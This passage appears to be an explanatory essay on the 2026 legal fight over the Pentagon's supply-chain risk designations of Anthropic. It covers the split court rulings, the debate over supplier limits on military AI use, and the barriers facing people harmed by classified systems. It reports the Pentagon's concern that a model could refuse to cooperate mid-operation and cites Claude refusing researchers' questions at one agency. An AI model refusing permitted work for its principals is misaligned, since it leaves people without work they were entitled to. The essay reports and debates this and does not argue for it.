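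At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

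Meanwhile, the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran. The Pentagon could not replace the model immediately, and it kept extending its deadline for doing so. A memorandum of 5 March gave its organisations 180 days, until 1 September, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives the final deadline as 30 September.

### Two courts and two statutes

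Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the law sends challenges under the two statutes to different places. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and the orders that went with it. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and did not want judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

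| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A Pentagon procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
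| Lack of a prior hearing | Unconstitutional | Excusable in the circumstances |
| Result | Designation cancelled for good | Designation stands |

Lin relied heavily on timing. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for about two years, and the record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Hegseth had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. That threat is weaker evidence than it looks, since a military that depends heavily on a supplier it distrusts might reasonably see it as both essential and dangerous. Michael's friendly email the day after the designation is harder to explain.

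The D.C. Circuit divided 2–1. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought Anthropic's influence over the model through training was enough to create a risk, even though the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The dissenting judge read the statute as requiring malice, as Lin had read the other statute.

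The Intercept was therefore right to report in September that a judge had overturned the designation, but the second designation survived and lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from defence contracts. Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide order and the wider ban on doing business with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

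If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on a prohibited-use list could lose its defence business even if it has deceived nobody. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatened to suspend an account over unpaid bills would also count as a supply chain risk. The majority might answer that it upheld one decision on one record, at the start of a war. Other suppliers will probably still treat the ruling as a warning. Anthropic told the California court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts, and that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

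Anthropic survived that pressure. It listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts an article quoting a CNBC interview with Michael. A smaller company that sold mainly to the armed forces might have had to give in.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The Pentagon argues that voters, who never elected Amodei, should decide through their government what the armed forces may do. Its military argument is that if every supplier added its own rules, a commander would have to know which company's product each system used and what that company's lawyers thought about the operation. A supplier that can interrupt a mission, or train its product to refuse, would also have a power over soldiers' lives that no army would give to a rifle maker.

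AI models also make such a power harder to detect. In July, government lawyers argued that the Pentagon cannot inspect a model like a piece of hardware because it is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" (Texas Public Radio, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That is true, but Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

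In the CNBC interview, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. If so, they would rule out much of what an army does. The court record describes much narrower demands from the company in early 2026, so he may have been referring to its general terms.

These arguments are good reasons to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but they are less convincing against Anthropic's request. Anthropic had no means of stopping a mission, and it wanted two limits that both sides would know in advance. The Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic demanded something more intrusive is Michael's claim about real-time calls for exceptions.

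Critics of "any lawful use" reply that, on a classified network, the user decides in secret what is lawful. John Yoo's secret opinions on warrantless surveillance, which his successors could not fully support, showed the danger of this. An elected president had authorised the surveillance, but voters could not judge a legal theory they had never heard of. A supplier's limit doesn't solve the problem, because the supplier may not see the use either, but it does at least mean the department's lawyers have to satisfy the supplier's terms as well as the law.

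Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 was much less contentious. Maven then used AI to pick out objects in drone video. After about 4,000 employees signed a protest, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. The Pentagon did not punish the company, which later returned to defence work. Google had asked only to leave, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay on its own terms, at a time when the military relied on its model and several rivals were ready to replace it. That reliance gave Anthropic less bargaining power than one might expect, because the government could threaten to compel the service.

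### What an injured person could prove in court

Depending on the harm, people harmed by a classified system may not know about the harm itself or may not know about the system's role in it. Suppose a model on a Secret network searches an American's phone locations and also proposes a house abroad as a target, which an aircraft then destroys. The American may never learn of the search. The family in the house knows about the strike but not that a model was involved.

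An American who sued would have to establish standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who regularly spoke to likely surveillance targets challenged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Supreme Court rejected their case 5–4 because the targets were secret and they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or certainly would. Someone who only suspects that a military model has processed their data would probably fail for the same reason, unless a leak or an official notice named them.

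The family would have a clear injury but would face the government's immunity. The main statute that lets people sue the United States for negligence excludes harm suffered in a foreign country and harm from combat in wartime. The Pentagon can make voluntary payments to victims, but courts usually cannot order it to. The family might sue the developer instead, though some courts have extended similar protection to contractors in war zones.

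If either case got further, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a civil case when its disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed and killed three civilian engineers. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, if possible without reading the document. No judge read the accident report in *Reynolds*. When the report became public decades later, the families found evidence of poor maintenance and, in their view, no secrets worth protecting.

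A case can continue without the privileged evidence if there is enough other proof. But a judge must dismiss it if the plaintiff cannot prove the claim any other way, if the defendant needs the secret for a valid defence, or if a trial would risk exposing the secret. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake and held in Afghanistan, lost his American case on these grounds in 2007, although newspapers had described his ordeal in detail. The family's case could be dismissed because their lawyers would need the model's logs to show that it had selected the house, or because the developer might need the same logs to show that it hadn't.

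### When the risk of later exposure deters

A rule that nobody checks today can still restrain an official who fears that someone will check it later. Suppose a secret breach has a 5% chance of being exposed each year, which gives it about a 23% chance of exposure within five years (1 − 0.95⁵). If one exposed breach in ten leads to a penalty, the official's risk of being penalized in that time is about 2.3%, and the penalty would have to be about 44 times as large as the benefit to deter a purely calculating person. If half of exposed breaches led to a penalty, one about nine times as large as the benefit would be enough. These figures are invented, but they suggest that reliable consequences after exposure could make up for much of the secrecy before it.

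Telephone companies faced such a choice after the attacks of September 2001. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records, partly because its executives feared heavy fines if the transfer proved illegal. Other large companies reportedly cooperated, and customers sued several of them once the surveillance became public. In 2008 Congress gave companies that had helped the government retroactive immunity, and the courts dismissed the lawsuits. A supplier that remembers this may expect to suffer little from exposure if it did what the government asked.

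A contractor that gets no such protection can still be ordered to pay damages. Photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public in 2004. In 2008, three former prisoners sued CACI, which had supplied interrogators. A jury ordered the company to pay them $42 million in November 2024. CACI denied responsibility and appealed.

Officials can also arrange protection from prosecution beforehand. In 2002 CIA lawyers sought a promise that the Justice Department would not prosecute the agency's interrogators. They received legal opinions instead, and in 2009 the Obama administration said it would not prosecute anyone who had relied on them in good faith. A president can also pardon federal and military offences. In 2019 Trump pardoned two Army officers, one convicted of murder in Afghanistan and the other awaiting trial on a murder charge from there. Officials who fear exposure may therefore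 ask for a lawyer's approval rather than stop.

The prospect of later exposure deters best when the rule is precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, the records survive and show who was responsible, and someone independent of that person can impose a penalty in time to affect them. For example, a major with 15 years left to serve has good reason to obey a flat ban on letting a model send coordinates to a weapon if the major's account name is in a log that the unit cannot alter. A political appointee has much less to fear over unlawful surveillance if they will leave in two years and have a secret legal opinion that it was not "intentional".
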